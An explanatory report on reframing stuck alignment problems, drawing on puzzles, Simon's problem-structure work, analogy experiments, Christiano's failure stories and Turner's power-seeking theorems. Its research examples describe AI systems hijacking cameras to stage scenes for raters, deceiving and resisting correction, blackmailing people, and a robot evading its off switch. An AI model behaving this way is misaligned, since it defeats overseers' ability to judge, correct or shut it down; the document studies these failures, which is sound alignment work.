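# Reframing stuck alignment problems: changing the formalism or borrowing a frame from another field

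## What a frame is, and what changing it can do

AI alignment is the research field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Parts of it are ordinary engineering, in which researchers measure a fault, try a fix and measure again. Other parts have resisted this approach because researchers disagree about how to state the problem. When work on such a problem stalls, a researcher can keep using the same tools or can reframe the problem, which means restating it in different mathematics, with different basic objects, or in the terms of another field such as economics. Sometimes the new statement solves the problem in a line, but sometimes it only supplies new vocabulary, and the people who adopt it may not notice for a while that nothing else has changed.

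### The basic terms

A frame is the set of basic objects, questions and assumptions someone uses to state a problem. For example, one engineer studying a town's traffic jams might count lanes and cars, take the number of trips as given, and ask where to widen the road. Another might count trips and starting hours, and ask which trips could happen at another time. Both are studying the same jams, but work on lanes won't lead to the idea of changing when the school opens.

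Writers also use "frame" for the way a speaker presents a matter to an audience, for a way of seeing that makes some features stand out, and for a whole framework of thought, including habits. This report uses the word more narrowly. An outlook counts as a frame only if someone can list its objects, questions and assumptions.

A formalism is the mathematical form of a frame, consisting of objects, axioms (statements assumed without proof) and rules of inference. A household ledger is close to a formalism. Its objects are sums of money, its axiom is that all income is either spent or saved, and its rules are those of arithmetic. A family can use the ledger to work out whether it can afford a second car, but the ledger has no place to record that nobody in the family likes driving.

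A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A thermostat has a simple policy of switching on the heating when the temperature falls below 19 degrees. In a modern AI system, the policy is usually a trained network, whose many numbers are set by a training procedure, not written by a programmer.

Reward is the number that a training procedure uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Someone teaching a dog to sit might give three biscuits for a quick sit, one for a slow sit and none for barking, and quick sits become more common. Reward is easy to confuse with a utility function, which also consists of numbers but uses them to rank outcomes. Theorists assume that an ideal agent maximizes expected utility, meaning that it picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Suppose a diner rates a meal at a crowded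 restaurant at 10, a meal at a quiet one at 6 and no meal at 0. He has a 70 percent chance of getting a table at the crowded restaurant and is certain of one at the quiet restaurant. The crowded restaurant's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is higher than 6, so he joins the queue there. A dog trained with biscuits may have no such ranking of outcomes.

Oversight means judging and correcting an AI system's work, including work the overseer could not do. A homeowner who hires an electrician to rewire her kitchen faces a smaller version of this task. She can flip the switches and call in an inspector, but she could not have done the wiring herself and cannot see inside the walls.

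### What it means to be stuck

Many hard problems are not stuck in the sense used here, because a solver can simply start working on them. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon described such problems in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He called a problem well structured to the extent that it has a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it, a space that can represent the start, the goal and everything in between, and a known set of legal moves. He added that the solver must be able to represent in such spaces whatever it learns along the way, that any model of the outside world must be accurate, and that all this must take a practical amount of computation.

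Designing a house meets almost none of these conditions. The architect starts without a definite criterion for a good house. The space of possible houses has no boundary, since someone may always think of another option, such as a geodesic dome or a house built of ice. Drawings and models predict the finished building imperfectly. Simon's example is Frank Lloyd Wright, whose roofs often leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

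An open alignment problem is stuck when it has no agreed formal statement, no test that would settle whether a proposed solution works, and no obvious next step. One example is getting an AI system to answer honestly when its users cannot check the answer. Researchers can define honesty for a network in several ways that are not equivalent. Users cannot run the natural test, which is to compare the answers with the truth. Training on more graded answers helps little if nobody can grade the answers that matter.

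A problem can remain stuck even after it is stated formally. Proving theorems in formal logic seems like the clearest case of a well-structured problem, but Simon pointed out that a problem beyond any reasonable amount of computation in its original space may be easy for a solver who can use knowledge from another space. He also suggested, admitting that he was exaggerating a little, that well-structured problems exist only because people formalize messy ones. If he is right, every formal statement of a problem reflects someone's choices, which can be changed.

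### The mutilated chessboard

In 1946, the philosopher Max Black asked whether 31 dominoes can cover a 64-square chessboard after two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed. Each domino covers two squares that share an edge, so 31 dominoes have exactly the same area as the 62 remaining squares.

Most people would start by laying dominoes. Each attempt leaves a couple of squares uncovered, but this doesn't prove that a covering is impossible, because there are always more arrangements to try. Counting colours does prove it. Every domino covers one black square and one white square, wherever it lies, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. The two missing corners are the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover it.

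John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the puzzle a test case in artificial intelligence. He wanted to know what a program would need to find such an argument. In *Creative Solutions to Problems*, McCarthy (1999) called a solution creative if it uses concepts absent from the problem statement and from the general knowledge around it. The colours meet that definition, or nearly. The word "chessboard" arguably brings them in already, but he observed that readers at first treat them as irrelevant, just as it is irrelevant whether the board is black and white or red and black. Psychologists have since used the puzzle to study how people think of using the colours.

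McCarthy had earlier shown how a formalism can hinder a proof. One can write the puzzle in first-order logic, a standard language for mechanical proof, by introducing a symbol for "a domino covers this square and its right-hand neighbour", another for the neighbour above, and so on. McCarthy's version of this language can express the impossibility claim but not the colouring argument, because it has no way to express the colour of a square or the number of squares with a given property. For that reason, McCarthy (1964) conjectured in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures* that programs would find the problem very difficult. In set theory, a richer language, one line defines a square's colour as the remainder when the sum of its row and column numbers is divided by two.

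The conjecture was only partly right. McCarthy reported in 1999 that a program by Mark Stickel had solved a version with 256 yes-or-no variables, one for each square and each direction in which a domino might point. The program took 80.3 seconds at first and 5.3 on a newer machine, so the original frame was workable for a board of this size, given a fast enough computer. But mathematicians later proved that resolution, a common rule for mechanical proof, needs exponentially long proofs on McCarthy's formulation as the board grows, while the colour argument stays one line long.

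The covering can also be proved impossible without colours. McCarthy's lectures set off an informal competition to find the least creative proof, and Shmuel Winograd of IBM offered this one. Suppose a covering exists. The top row has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares in the second row, so an odd number of dominoes must also extend into the third, and so on through all seven boundaries between rows. The sum of seven odd numbers is odd, so the total number of vertical dominoes is odd. The same reasoning applied to columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is odd too. The total must therefore be even, but a covering would use 31 dominoes, so none exists.

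Marvin Minsky of MIT counted along the diagonals. Starting next to a missing corner, he worked out how many dominoes must cross from each diagonal to the next (2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3). He found that the dominoes arriving from each side cover only three squares of the eight-square middle diagonal, which leaves two uncovered. His calculation is specific to the 8 × 8 board. McCarthy remarked that counting colours shows why a calculation like Minsky's must leave two squares uncovered on every board with an even side. This is a reason to prefer counting colours even for someone who already has a proof.

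### Number scrabble

Two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and each number can be taken only once. The first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. The game is tiring to play in your head because each player has to keep adding up her own pairs and her opponent's to see which third number would make 15.

University of Kentucky's *Game of Fifteen*, a classroom handout, records how a class found an easier way. The students noticed that play felt like noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), with blocked threats, double threats and drawn games. So they listed the winning sets, of which there are eight: 9-5-1, 8-5-2, 7-5-3, 6-5-4, 8-1-6, 6-7-2, 2-9-4 and 4-3-8. Noughts and crosses also has eight winning lines. The number 5 appears in four sets, as the centre square lies on four lines. Each even number appears in three, like a corner, and each of the other odd numbers in two, like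 the middle of a side. Put 5 in the centre, 1 above it and 3 to its left, and the winning sets force all the rest:

| 8 | 1 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 |

In this magic square, every row, column and diagonal sums to 15, and no other three of the numbers do. A player who takes a number is therefore marking a cell, and completes a line by collecting a winning set.

Suppose the first player takes 5 and her opponent takes 1. She takes 8, and he takes 2 to stop 8 + 5 + 2. Then she takes 4, which guarantees her a win, because 3 would complete 8 + 4 + 3, 6 would complete 5 + 4 + 6, and he can take only one of them. With the numbers alone, one has to search for those sums. On the square, she holds the centre and both left-hand corners, with two open lines, and anyone who has played noughts and crosses can see at a glance that she will win.

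Unlike the colouring, the square adds no fact about the game, since anyone can rebuild the numbers from the grid and the grid from the numbers. Simon, who devised and named the game, called two representations informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other without loss, and computationally equivalent if one can also draw the same conclusions from each with about the same amount of work. *Informational equivalence but computational differences?* (Waszek, 2023) explains and criticizes these terms. Its own example is a university that shelves its paper student files by student number. When a student forgets the number, the archivists have to go through the files one by one. If the same files were shelved by name, the archivists could find the right one in a moment.

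The colouring can reasonably be described as a newly discovered truth, which is all that some sceptics think a "new frame" is. That description fits number scrabble badly, because the rules already determine everything the magic square shows, and the player gains only speed. The gain also depends on the player. Waszek concludes that Simon's approach compares representations only together with a particular way of using them, and the magic square would not help someone who had never played noughts and crosses. Similarly, a frame from economics would presumably do little for a researcher who knows its vocabulary but none of its theorems.

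### Dissolve, reduce, relocate, rename

A restatement can have four results, and it takes some care to tell which one has occurred.

To dissolve a difficulty is to show that it came from an assumption of the old frame that one can give up, so that nothing remains to be solved. Someone looking for the right arrangement of dominoes assumes that one exists. The colour count shows that none does, so she can stop looking. But if she is tiling a real floor of that shape, two squares are still bare, and she will have to cut a tile. It therefore helps to state the difficulty plainly, giving a concrete example of what goes wrong and using no frame's special terms. In this case the plain statement is "The floor is not covered", which is still true after the colour count has dissolved "I cannot find the arrangement".

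Reducing a difficulty means replacing it with a smaller or better understood one. Colouring the board reduces the question of whether a covering exists from a vast search to a comparison of 32 with 30. Number scrabble reduces to a game whose best play is widely known, as is the fact that two careful players always draw. A reduction can also leave part of the difficulty unsolved. If we remove both black neighbours of a white corner and two other white squares from a full board, 30 squares of each colour remain. The colour count then doesn't rule out a covering, but none exists, because no domino can cover the corner.

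Relocating a difficulty means moving it, undiminished, into an assumption, an input or another component. For example, one could test whether dominoes can cover any given damaged board by looking it up in a complete list of the boards they can cover. The method is correct and the look-up is quick, but all the difficulty is now in compiling the list. Waszek's archive is a milder case, because shelving by name makes new files harder to insert, and the archivists must occasionally rearrange the shelves to make room. If they fetch files far more often than they add them, the total work still falls, so the change partly relocates the difficulty and partly reduces it. Mixed results like this are probably typical outside puzzles.

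That leaves renaming, which restates the difficulty in new words with no new consequence. An obvious example is to call a board "harmonious" if dominoes can cover it, then ask whether the damaged board is harmonious. Renaming is harder to notice when the vocabulary is borrowed from another field. Suppose each square is a person who will pair up only with an immediate neighbour, and the question is whether everyone can find a partner. This is still renaming, because every question about partners is equivalent to a question about dominoes. It becomes a reduction when somebody applies a result from the mathematics of matching. Solipsys' *The Mutilated Chessboard Revisited*, a web article on the puzzle, gives the result in a usable form. To prove that dominoes cannot cover a board, it is enough to find a collection of squares of one colour that together touch fewer squares of the other colour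 than the collection contains. On Black's board, the 32 squares of one colour touch only 30 of the other. On the board with the stranded corner, where counting colours failed, the collection is a single white square that touches no black ones.

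## Establishing that the frame is the obstacle

A researcher who is stuck can work harder within the same frame, relax the problem, or change the frame. Relaxing the problem means dropping or weakening some of its constraints until she can make progress, then restoring them. Changing the frame can mean dropping just one axiom, but it usually takes the most work, because her colleagues have to learn the new frame too and old results may not carry over. So it makes sense to look for evidence against the old frame before giving it up.

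The best reason to keep a frame is that nobody has yet done a known calculation or experiment that bears on the question. The alignment theorist Paul Christiano (2021) gives an example in *My research methodology*. Suppose theorists have shown that a safe training method costs more than ordinary training by some limited factor. It matters enormously whether that factor is 1.01 or 101, and someone has to measure it, because rethinking what "safe" means won't reveal it.

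### Telling the story of a failure

A faulty frame tends to show in how proposals fail, so a researcher needs a record of failures. Christiano produces one by alternating between proposing a training algorithm and trying to tell a concrete, plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. He rejects the algorithm if he finds one such story, even if the events are unlikely, because he wants a method that works whatever neural networks turn out to learn. He expects this to be quicker than running experiments, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it behaves in practice.

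His simplest story concerns an AI that watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any action. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for plans that would rate highly. If the AI's predictions draw on facts that the raters don't understand, some plan may take control of the cameras by steps that mean nothing to a human viewer and then show a staged scene. The search will select that plan because the scene looks better than anything that could really happen.

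Christiano adds details to such stories, like an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, because details can reveal that a story makes no sense. They revealed this about one of his own stories, in which an AI predicts the world by simulating its atoms. No computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He then let the AI use a coarser model whose concepts are still foreign to people, and the story still ended in the same failure.

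Christiano defends these stories against the objection that real networks don't learn anything as tidy as the models in them. He argues that capable networks will probably take many steps that resemble simple reasoning, and he doubts that a method which fails on simple reasoning would succeed on a more complicated kind. He admits that "plausible" has no exact definition. He put the chance of finding an algorithm that survives every story at 25 to 50 percent.

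Researchers have since presented the method as a dialogue between a builder, who makes proposals, and a breaker, who looks for counterexamples. Abram Demski, who has written about using this game on confused problems, treats it as cooperative. Both players want a plan that works, but the builder guards against rejecting good plans and the breaker guards against accepting bad ones. A helpful breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. If she can find only fiddly technical faults, the informal plan has done well and the builder should make it more precise.

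Demski also watches for words that keep coming up in the players' arguments, such as "agent", "values" and "optimization". If confusion about these words is holding up the game, the players need what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls deconfusion. The wiki page *Deconfusion* quotes the institute's definition, which is roughly the ability to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

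The game can also mislead. One critic complained that builders design around unconfirmed dangers until they are exploring only a small, contorted set of solutions. For example, if a builder proposes rewarding an AI for approaching diamonds, a breaker will point out that the AI might learn to pursue the reward signal instead. The critic conjectured that a network first trained on human text won't represent its own training in much detail, so the early rewards might attach to its concept of a diamond. Demski answered that the builder can respond by testing this, though he doubted that we could learn much from today's networks about far more capable ones. The complaint seems fair to me at least when players hastily let a breaker's guess end a line of research that an experiment could have kept open.

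### What the failures have in common

When every proposal fails at the same step, the frame may be the obstacle. After the camera story, Christiano considered giving the raters AI assistants to point out consequences they had missed. But the AI may have found its model of the world through a search too large to divide among assistants, in which case they couldn't tell what the model predicts about computers outside the cameras' view. He then considered searching only for models that a person can understand. But facts connecting a model's low-level concepts to everyday ones make it more complicated without improving its predictions of the video, so the search doesn't favor models that include them. All three proposals fail at the step where a person must tell a good outcome from a staged one.

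This is evidence that another kind of assistant won't be enough, but it doesn't show that a better frame exists. Anyone who places 30 dominoes on the mutilated chessboard will find that the two bare squares are the same colour. That pattern points to both a useful concept and an impossible task. If the failure stories pile up and Christiano can't think of a new algorithm, he tries to combine them into one account of why alignment might be impossible, which he would count as a kind of success.

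Another sign that the frame may be the obstacle is that very different counterexamples rely on the same assumption. In *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, Alex Turner (2020) describes trying to stop an AI from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. He assumed he had to list the effects and decide who was to blame for each. An AI that takes the blame for everything will stop people from breaking their own vases, while one that takes the blame only for what it caused can gain by blackmailing people into breaking vases in ways that don't officially count as its doing. These failures are opposites, but both depend on assigning blame, and Turner at first concluded that the problem had no clean solution.

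Turner's eventual proposal, attainable utility preservation, penalizes the AI for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals, without assigning blame. In one small test world, the agent could shove a box irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer path around it, and the penalty favored the longer path. But the penalty compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, which creates a new failure. In a 2021 interview with Turner on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan described an agent that has opened a door and let in a wind that will soon break a vase. The penalty discourages closing the door because that would change what happens by default. Turner didn't know of a clean fix. Giving up blame removed two counterexamples, but some of the difficulty now lies in choosing what counts as doing nothing.

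People may also mistake a disagreement about a definition for one about a prediction. In the comments on *My research methodology*, readers objected that Christiano called severe misalignment a "strange" failure while agreeing that naive training would produce it. He explained that he meant strange in the way it would be strange if unzipping a file made your computer start logging your keystrokes. That can easily happen without precautions, but good code should prevent it. He changed the wording and said the larger disagreement was about how long improvised safety methods would hold up, which is a prediction that evidence could bear on.

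Changing a word was enough there, but sometimes the definition blocks the work. Suppose a clown steals millions of dollars from a crime syndicate and burns the money. Did he gain power? If power is something one either has or lacks, people can argue about this without settling it. If we instead ask how each action changed his ability to achieve goals in general, we can say that the theft increased it and burning the money reduced it. A rough check is to ask each side for an observation that it expects and the other side doesn't. If neither can name one but they still disagree, they probably need to fix the definition before working on the theory.

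### Four plain statements

A good failure story becomes a plain statement of the difficulty once you take out the words that belong to a particular frame. This is harder than it sounds, because many of those words are also ordinary ones. Programmers have often labelled parts of their programs "understand" or "goal", and a passage quoted in an essay on the *danger of suggestive terminology* identifies this habit as a major source of simple-mindedness in AI programs. Someone who writes "the network learned the wrong goal" has assumed that the network contains a goal. Writing "it collected keys and left the chests shut" avoids that assumption, so people who disagree about what is inside the network can still agree that this happened.

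Four open problems in alignment look like this:

- (a) What will a trained system pursue in situations unlike its training? Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In a world with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.
- (b) What marks off an agent in a physical world with no built-in boundaries? A company tests a purchasing program and finds no fault. Once in use, the program leaves notes in a shared file, another program reads them, and together they place orders that neither would have placed alone. The engineers can't say which thing they should have tested.
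- (c) How can anyone reward correct answers when the judge cannot check them? Raters give their highest marks to a staged video because they can't tell that the cameras are showing a fiction.
- (d) How can an agent pursue goals and not resist being shut down? A delivery robot is about to knock over a lamp. Its owner reaches for the off switch, and the robot rolls out of reach and delivers the parcel.

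The questions still use the words "agent", "pursue" and "goals", which some frames would redefine, so the stories are included as well. However a new frame describes agents, it should help the company's engineers decide what to test.

People can also accept the story and disagree about its importance. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doesn't dispute what happened with the keys but points out that the agent was very simple. When he described the strategy to GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, it replied that hoarding keys would be counterproductive. That shows the model can recognize the mistake when it is pointed out, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do after training of its own, which is the question in (a).

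### Relaxing the problem

An easier version of the problem is often worth trying before changing the frame. Turner recommends taking the simplest case that is still confusing and adding simplifying assumptions that leave some of the difficulty in place. He had in mind Claude Shannon's early work on chess, which included a perfect chess-playing algorithm that needed unlimited computing power. If someone can't write even that program, faster computers won't solve their problem.

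He stopped framing the problem in terms of blame by imagining that he had tools he lacked. He started with unlimited computing power, which didn't help, and then added a perfect model of the world. When he also imagined a utility function that fully captured human preferences, the answer became almost obvious, because harm would be a loss of the ability to satisfy those preferences. Nobody has such a function, so he replaced it with many arbitrary ones.

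Relaxation doesn't work on a badly posed question. Turner's example is free will, where it is hard to say what an easier version would be. If a researcher finds that every simplification makes her problem either trivial or just as confusing, she has some reason to suspect the frame.

His other example began in 2019, when he asked why very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as getting money or staying switched on. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence. Turner had made no progress thinking about it in arbitrary computable environments, so he switched to small deterministic Markov decision processes. These have finitely many states, each with a reward, and each action leads to one known next state. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

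After half an hour in front of a whiteboard, he remembered a paper that described such environments in a dual form, which compares trajectories, the sequences of states an agent could pass through, instead of policies. For each trajectory, one counts the visits to each state, discounting later visits, then multiplies each discounted count by that state's reward and adds up the results. Choosing a best policy then becomes choosing a trajectory with the largest sum.

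Here is a small case from his work. From the start, an agent can go to *candy* and stay there forever. Or it can go to *wait*, and from there to *chocolate* or *hug*, where it also stays. There are three trajectories. If we leave out the reward at the start, which they share, and put the sums on a common scale, they are worth:

- candy: R(candy)
- wait, then chocolate: (1 − γ) R(wait) + γ R(chocolate)
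- wait, then hug: (1 − γ) R(wait) + γ R(hug)

Suppose we draw each reward independently from the same distribution, and ties never happen. When γ is close to 1, the reward at *wait* hardly matters, so the best trajectory ends in the state with the highest reward. Each of the three end states is equally likely to be that state, and two of them lie beyond *wait*, so waiting is best for two thirds of reward functions. We can check this by assigning rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the end states in all six possible orders. *Candy* gets the 3 in two of them, and waiting is best in the other four.

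When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, so *candy* and *wait* are about equally likely to be best. If the rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that waiting is best is exactly 1/2 + γ/6.

Turner defines the power of a state as roughly the average, over reward functions, of the best result an agent can get from there. The average maximum of *n* uniform draws between 0 and 1 is *n*/(*n* + 1), so *candy* has power 1/2 because it has one possible future, and *wait* has power 2/3 because it has two. If *candy* is replaced with "switched off", the example models difficulty (d). In a larger world with ten other end states, being switched off is best for only one reward function in eleven.

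In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a general version: certain symmetries of the environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power. The proof doesn't need independent rewards. One can start with any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards, and count the outcomes, as with the 3, 2 and 1.

### From optimal policies back to trained ones

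The relaxed problem now has an answer, but the original question was about systems that people train. A commenter on Turner's essay described the skill as alternating between "could we solve problem X if we assume Y?" and "can we assume Y?". Researchers can easily neglect the second question once they have proved theorems that address the first.

One worry is that the answer depends on how we count states. Suppose an agent that goes for candy can choose among three flavours, each with its own end state and reward. Now three of the five end states lie on that side, and 60 percent of reward functions favour candy. Thorstad makes this objection on a larger scale. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a big network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. By the theorem's logic, under most reward functions the agent would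 now go there. If real agents would go, we have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would see that one Dreamland state is much like another, then counting states is a poor guide to what they do, including whether they avoid shutdown.

I think this is a strong objection to predicting behaviour from the count alone. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that an agent with aims in the outside world usually can't achieve them while switched off.

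An early critic told Turner that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, because the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power. Turner defended his models as a first approximation, like a physicist's spherical cow. He later wrote that the critic was right and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful.

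Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality in a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, noting that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal". They extended the results to other ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning. But Turner has since warned against inferring what training will produce by counting the possibilities. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that fits those answers gets most other sums wrong, yet such networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen. Something about training picks out unusual functions, and we can't identify it by counting functions.

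He still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan by ranking outcomes internally. Whether training produces such systems is part of question (a). As early as the 2021 AXRP interview, he called maximizing an objective "an unnatural or improper frame" for the properties we want from advanced AI. The relaxation explained well why many goals share intermediate steps, but left open what a trained network will do when someone tries to turn it off.

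### Feeling productive

Researchers can't reliably tell from the inside when a line of work is going nowhere. The organizer of a planning workshop gave three junior alignment researchers levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Before making a move, they had to write a complete plan and estimate how likely it was to work. Each researcher decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption held, then gave that assumption a probability of about 70 percent. When the plan failed, they did the same with another assumption. Together they made nine predictions at 60 or 70 percent, and all nine were wrong.

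This was a small, informal exercise, and designers deliberately make puzzles more misleading than problems found in nature. A later group with more experienced members did better. One solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. Still, a puzzle has a solution and you find out at once when you are wrong. Neither may be true of an alignment plan, so I don't expect research to be easier to get right.

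The organizer had fooled himself in a similar way on a physics problem. He tried several approaches, built models, and made and revised estimates. It all felt reasonable and productive, but his answer was wrong. His study partner, who had relied more on thought experiments, got it right.

The same feeling of progress can keep a researcher in a frame that isn't working or draw her into a new one, where translating old results provides plenty of easy work. She needs separate tests to tell whether the translation has removed any of the difficulty. Meanwhile, she can write down before each attempt what she expects it to show and how confident she is. If she has written "70 percent" three times and been wrong three times, she has some evidence to weigh against her feeling that the fourth attempt is going well.

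## Finding candidate frames

A researcher who has given up on her frame might find another by restating the problem in a form that is easier to work with, noticing a feature she has been ignoring, remembering a solved problem with the same structure, or showing the problem to somebody from another field. Psychologists have studied much of this with puzzles, because they know the answers and can time how long people take to reach them. Puzzles are poor models of research in many ways, but the experiments show where people get stuck.

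### Equivalent puzzles that differ in difficulty

In the Tower of Hanoi, three disks of different sizes sit on three pegs. The solver moves one disk at a time from the top of a pile to another peg, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one, until the disks are in the required arrangement. John Hayes and Herbert Simon disguised this puzzle as a story about three monsters of different sizes, each holding a globe of the wrong size. In one version, the monsters pass the globes around, so the globes correspond to the disks and the monsters to the pegs. In another, each monster keeps its globe and changes the globe's size, so the monsters correspond to the disks and the three possible globe sizes to the pegs.

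People took about twice as long, on average, when the monsters changed the globes as when they passed them around, even though anyone who translated either story correctly could copy the moves of a known solution. *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon, 1985) compared more of these disguises and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original puzzle with disks and pegs. Solvers explored for a while without making progress, then headed quickly for the goal once they could plan two moves together. The paper attributes much of the difference to memory. Solvers can see which real disk is on top, but in the monster versions they have to remember the corresponding rule and check it at every move, which makes planning harder.

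A puzzle can become easier, even when its story stays the same, if the solver can move its pieces. *Thinking With a Mouse* describes an experiment in which people who manipulated the size-changing puzzle on a screen solved it in half the time taken by people using paper and pencil. So before looking for a new theory, a stuck researcher could try building a small working model of her problem, or drawing one in which illegal moves are obvious. Alex Turner made this kind of change when he switched from policies to trajectories.

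### Noticing what never changes

Sometimes a solver needs to notice something new. In 1990, Kaplan and Simon's *In Search of Insight* reported an experiment in which people tried the mutilated chessboard puzzle on one of four boards. One was blank, one had ordinary colours, and the other two had words on alternate squares, either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as those with the blank one and needed fewer hints. The other two groups fell in between. Presumably "bread" and "butter" drew attention because they are out of place on a chessboard, while ordinary colours are easy to overlook.

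Without such help, one participant, a graduate student in chemical engineering, worked on the puzzle for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without finding the proof. Kaplan and Simon argued that successful solvers look for properties that stay the same from one failed attempt to the next, such as the colour of the two squares left over. *What makes an insight problem?* describes their work as an exception to the poor record of theories that explain insight as ordinary information processing, because it attributes success to rules of thumb that narrow the possibilities.

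An alignment researcher who compares her failure stories should write down even the constants that seem too obvious to mention, such as the fact that the judge sees a plan only after the system has chosen it. Most of these constants will be useless, but she is unlikely to question one she hasn't written down.

A hint about the frame may not be enough either. In Katona's five-square problem, the solver has to move three matches to turn five squares into four. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports that separate hints about where to start searching and about how to represent the problem had little effect in a test with 168 participants. In the paper's model, insight is an interplay between search and representation. This suggests being patient with a new frame, since a researcher may adopt the right objects and still start with the wrong calculation.

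### The general and the tumour

Remembering a solved problem is harder than it sounds, even a few minutes after reading the solution. Psychologists often test this with a problem devised by Karl Duncker. A doctor has a ray that can destroy a patient's stomach tumour, but at full strength it also destroys the healthy tissue in its path. At lower strengths it harms neither. One answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

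Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, began by giving some people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads to it will explode under a large force, so he divides his army into small groups and sends them down all the roads at once. When told that the story might help, 76 percent of its readers proposed converging rays, compared with 8 percent of people who had no story.

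Far fewer people solved the problem when nobody mentioned the connection. In another experiment, people memorized the general's story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of recall, and then tried to work out how to save the patient. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 succeeded. Of the 15 who got no hint, only 3 did, and 2 of those gave partial answers and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups had remembered the general's story about equally well. Bauernschmidt later replicated the advantage of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

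Gick and Holyoak tested whether people are more likely to notice a useful analogy when they are already stuck on a problem, as anecdotes suggest. They had some participants work on the tumour problem for ten minutes before reading the story, and it made no difference. Without a hint, 35 percent of these participants found the solution after the story, compared with 41 percent of those who had read it first. With a hint, the total across both groups rose to 76 percent. Ten other people took a break from the problem to read an irrelevant story, and none of them solved it afterwards.

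Gick and Holyoak's participants were students working briefly on one medical problem, and the two warned against generalizing too far. A researcher has months to work on a problem and cares more about the answer. Still, the students had a usable solution in memory and mostly needed to know that they should look for it. It is probably worth deliberately going through solved problems and asking whether each one applies, instead of waiting to be reminded of one.

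An analogy can also make people think of fewer alternatives. Readers of the general's story proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions, while people without a story proposed 2.12. Of the people without a story, 28 percent suggested something like protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, but only 2 percent of the story's readers did. One participant in a related experiment said he liked his first solution so much that he found it hard to think of others.

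Bad solutions can transfer too. When Gick and Holyoak asked people to solve the general's problem themselves, 24 suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another. Ten of them then suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with 3 of the other 21 people. This doesn't help because repeated weak rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The instructions asked for every idea, including rejected ones, so some of these people may have seen the flaw. In research, it seems sensible to write down your own ideas before reading how another field handled a similar problem, then check each borrowed solution against the original difficulty.

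### Making an analogy easier to notice

People are much more likely to reuse an earlier solution when the earlier problem looks like the new one. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) tested 21 psychology students three to seven days after the students had covered the tumour problem in class. The students had to work out how to repair a light bulb's filament with a laser without breaking the glass, given that a beam strong enough to fuse the filament would also break the glass. Without a hint, 81 percent proposed converging lasers, compared with 10 percent of a group whose textbooks had not described the tumour problem.

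The light bulb example came from a participant in the 1980 study who remembered an advertisement about this sort of repair. The example has almost the same structure as the fortress story, but a laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is. Holyoak and Koh proposed that each shared feature gives a memory a little activation, and the memory comes to mind when the total is high enough. Superficial features therefore help to select an analogy, though they contribute nothing to the solution. In a second experiment, they found that both superficial and structural features affected whether people used an analogy unprompted. Once someone had pointed the analogy out, structural features mattered more.

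This makes frames in distant fields hard to find, because problems there share few superficial features with the researcher's own. One remedy is to compare several examples and identify what they have in common. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak found that a single story gave little help, even when they added a statement of the principle or a diagram. Two stories worked better, especially for people who clearly described what the stories shared. The second story was about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw their buckets of water on a blaze at the same moment.

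Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested how much of this benefit came from the comparison and whether it lasted. Everyone in the table below read two stories about converging forces. Those tested after a delay spent about half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before trying the tumour problem.

| Use of the stories | Time before the tumour problem | Solved without a hint | Solved in total |
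|---|---|---|---|
| Compared | none | 47% | 68% |
| Not compared | none | 16% | 74% |
| Compared | 30 minutes | 11% | 71% |
| Compared | one week | 7% | 47% |

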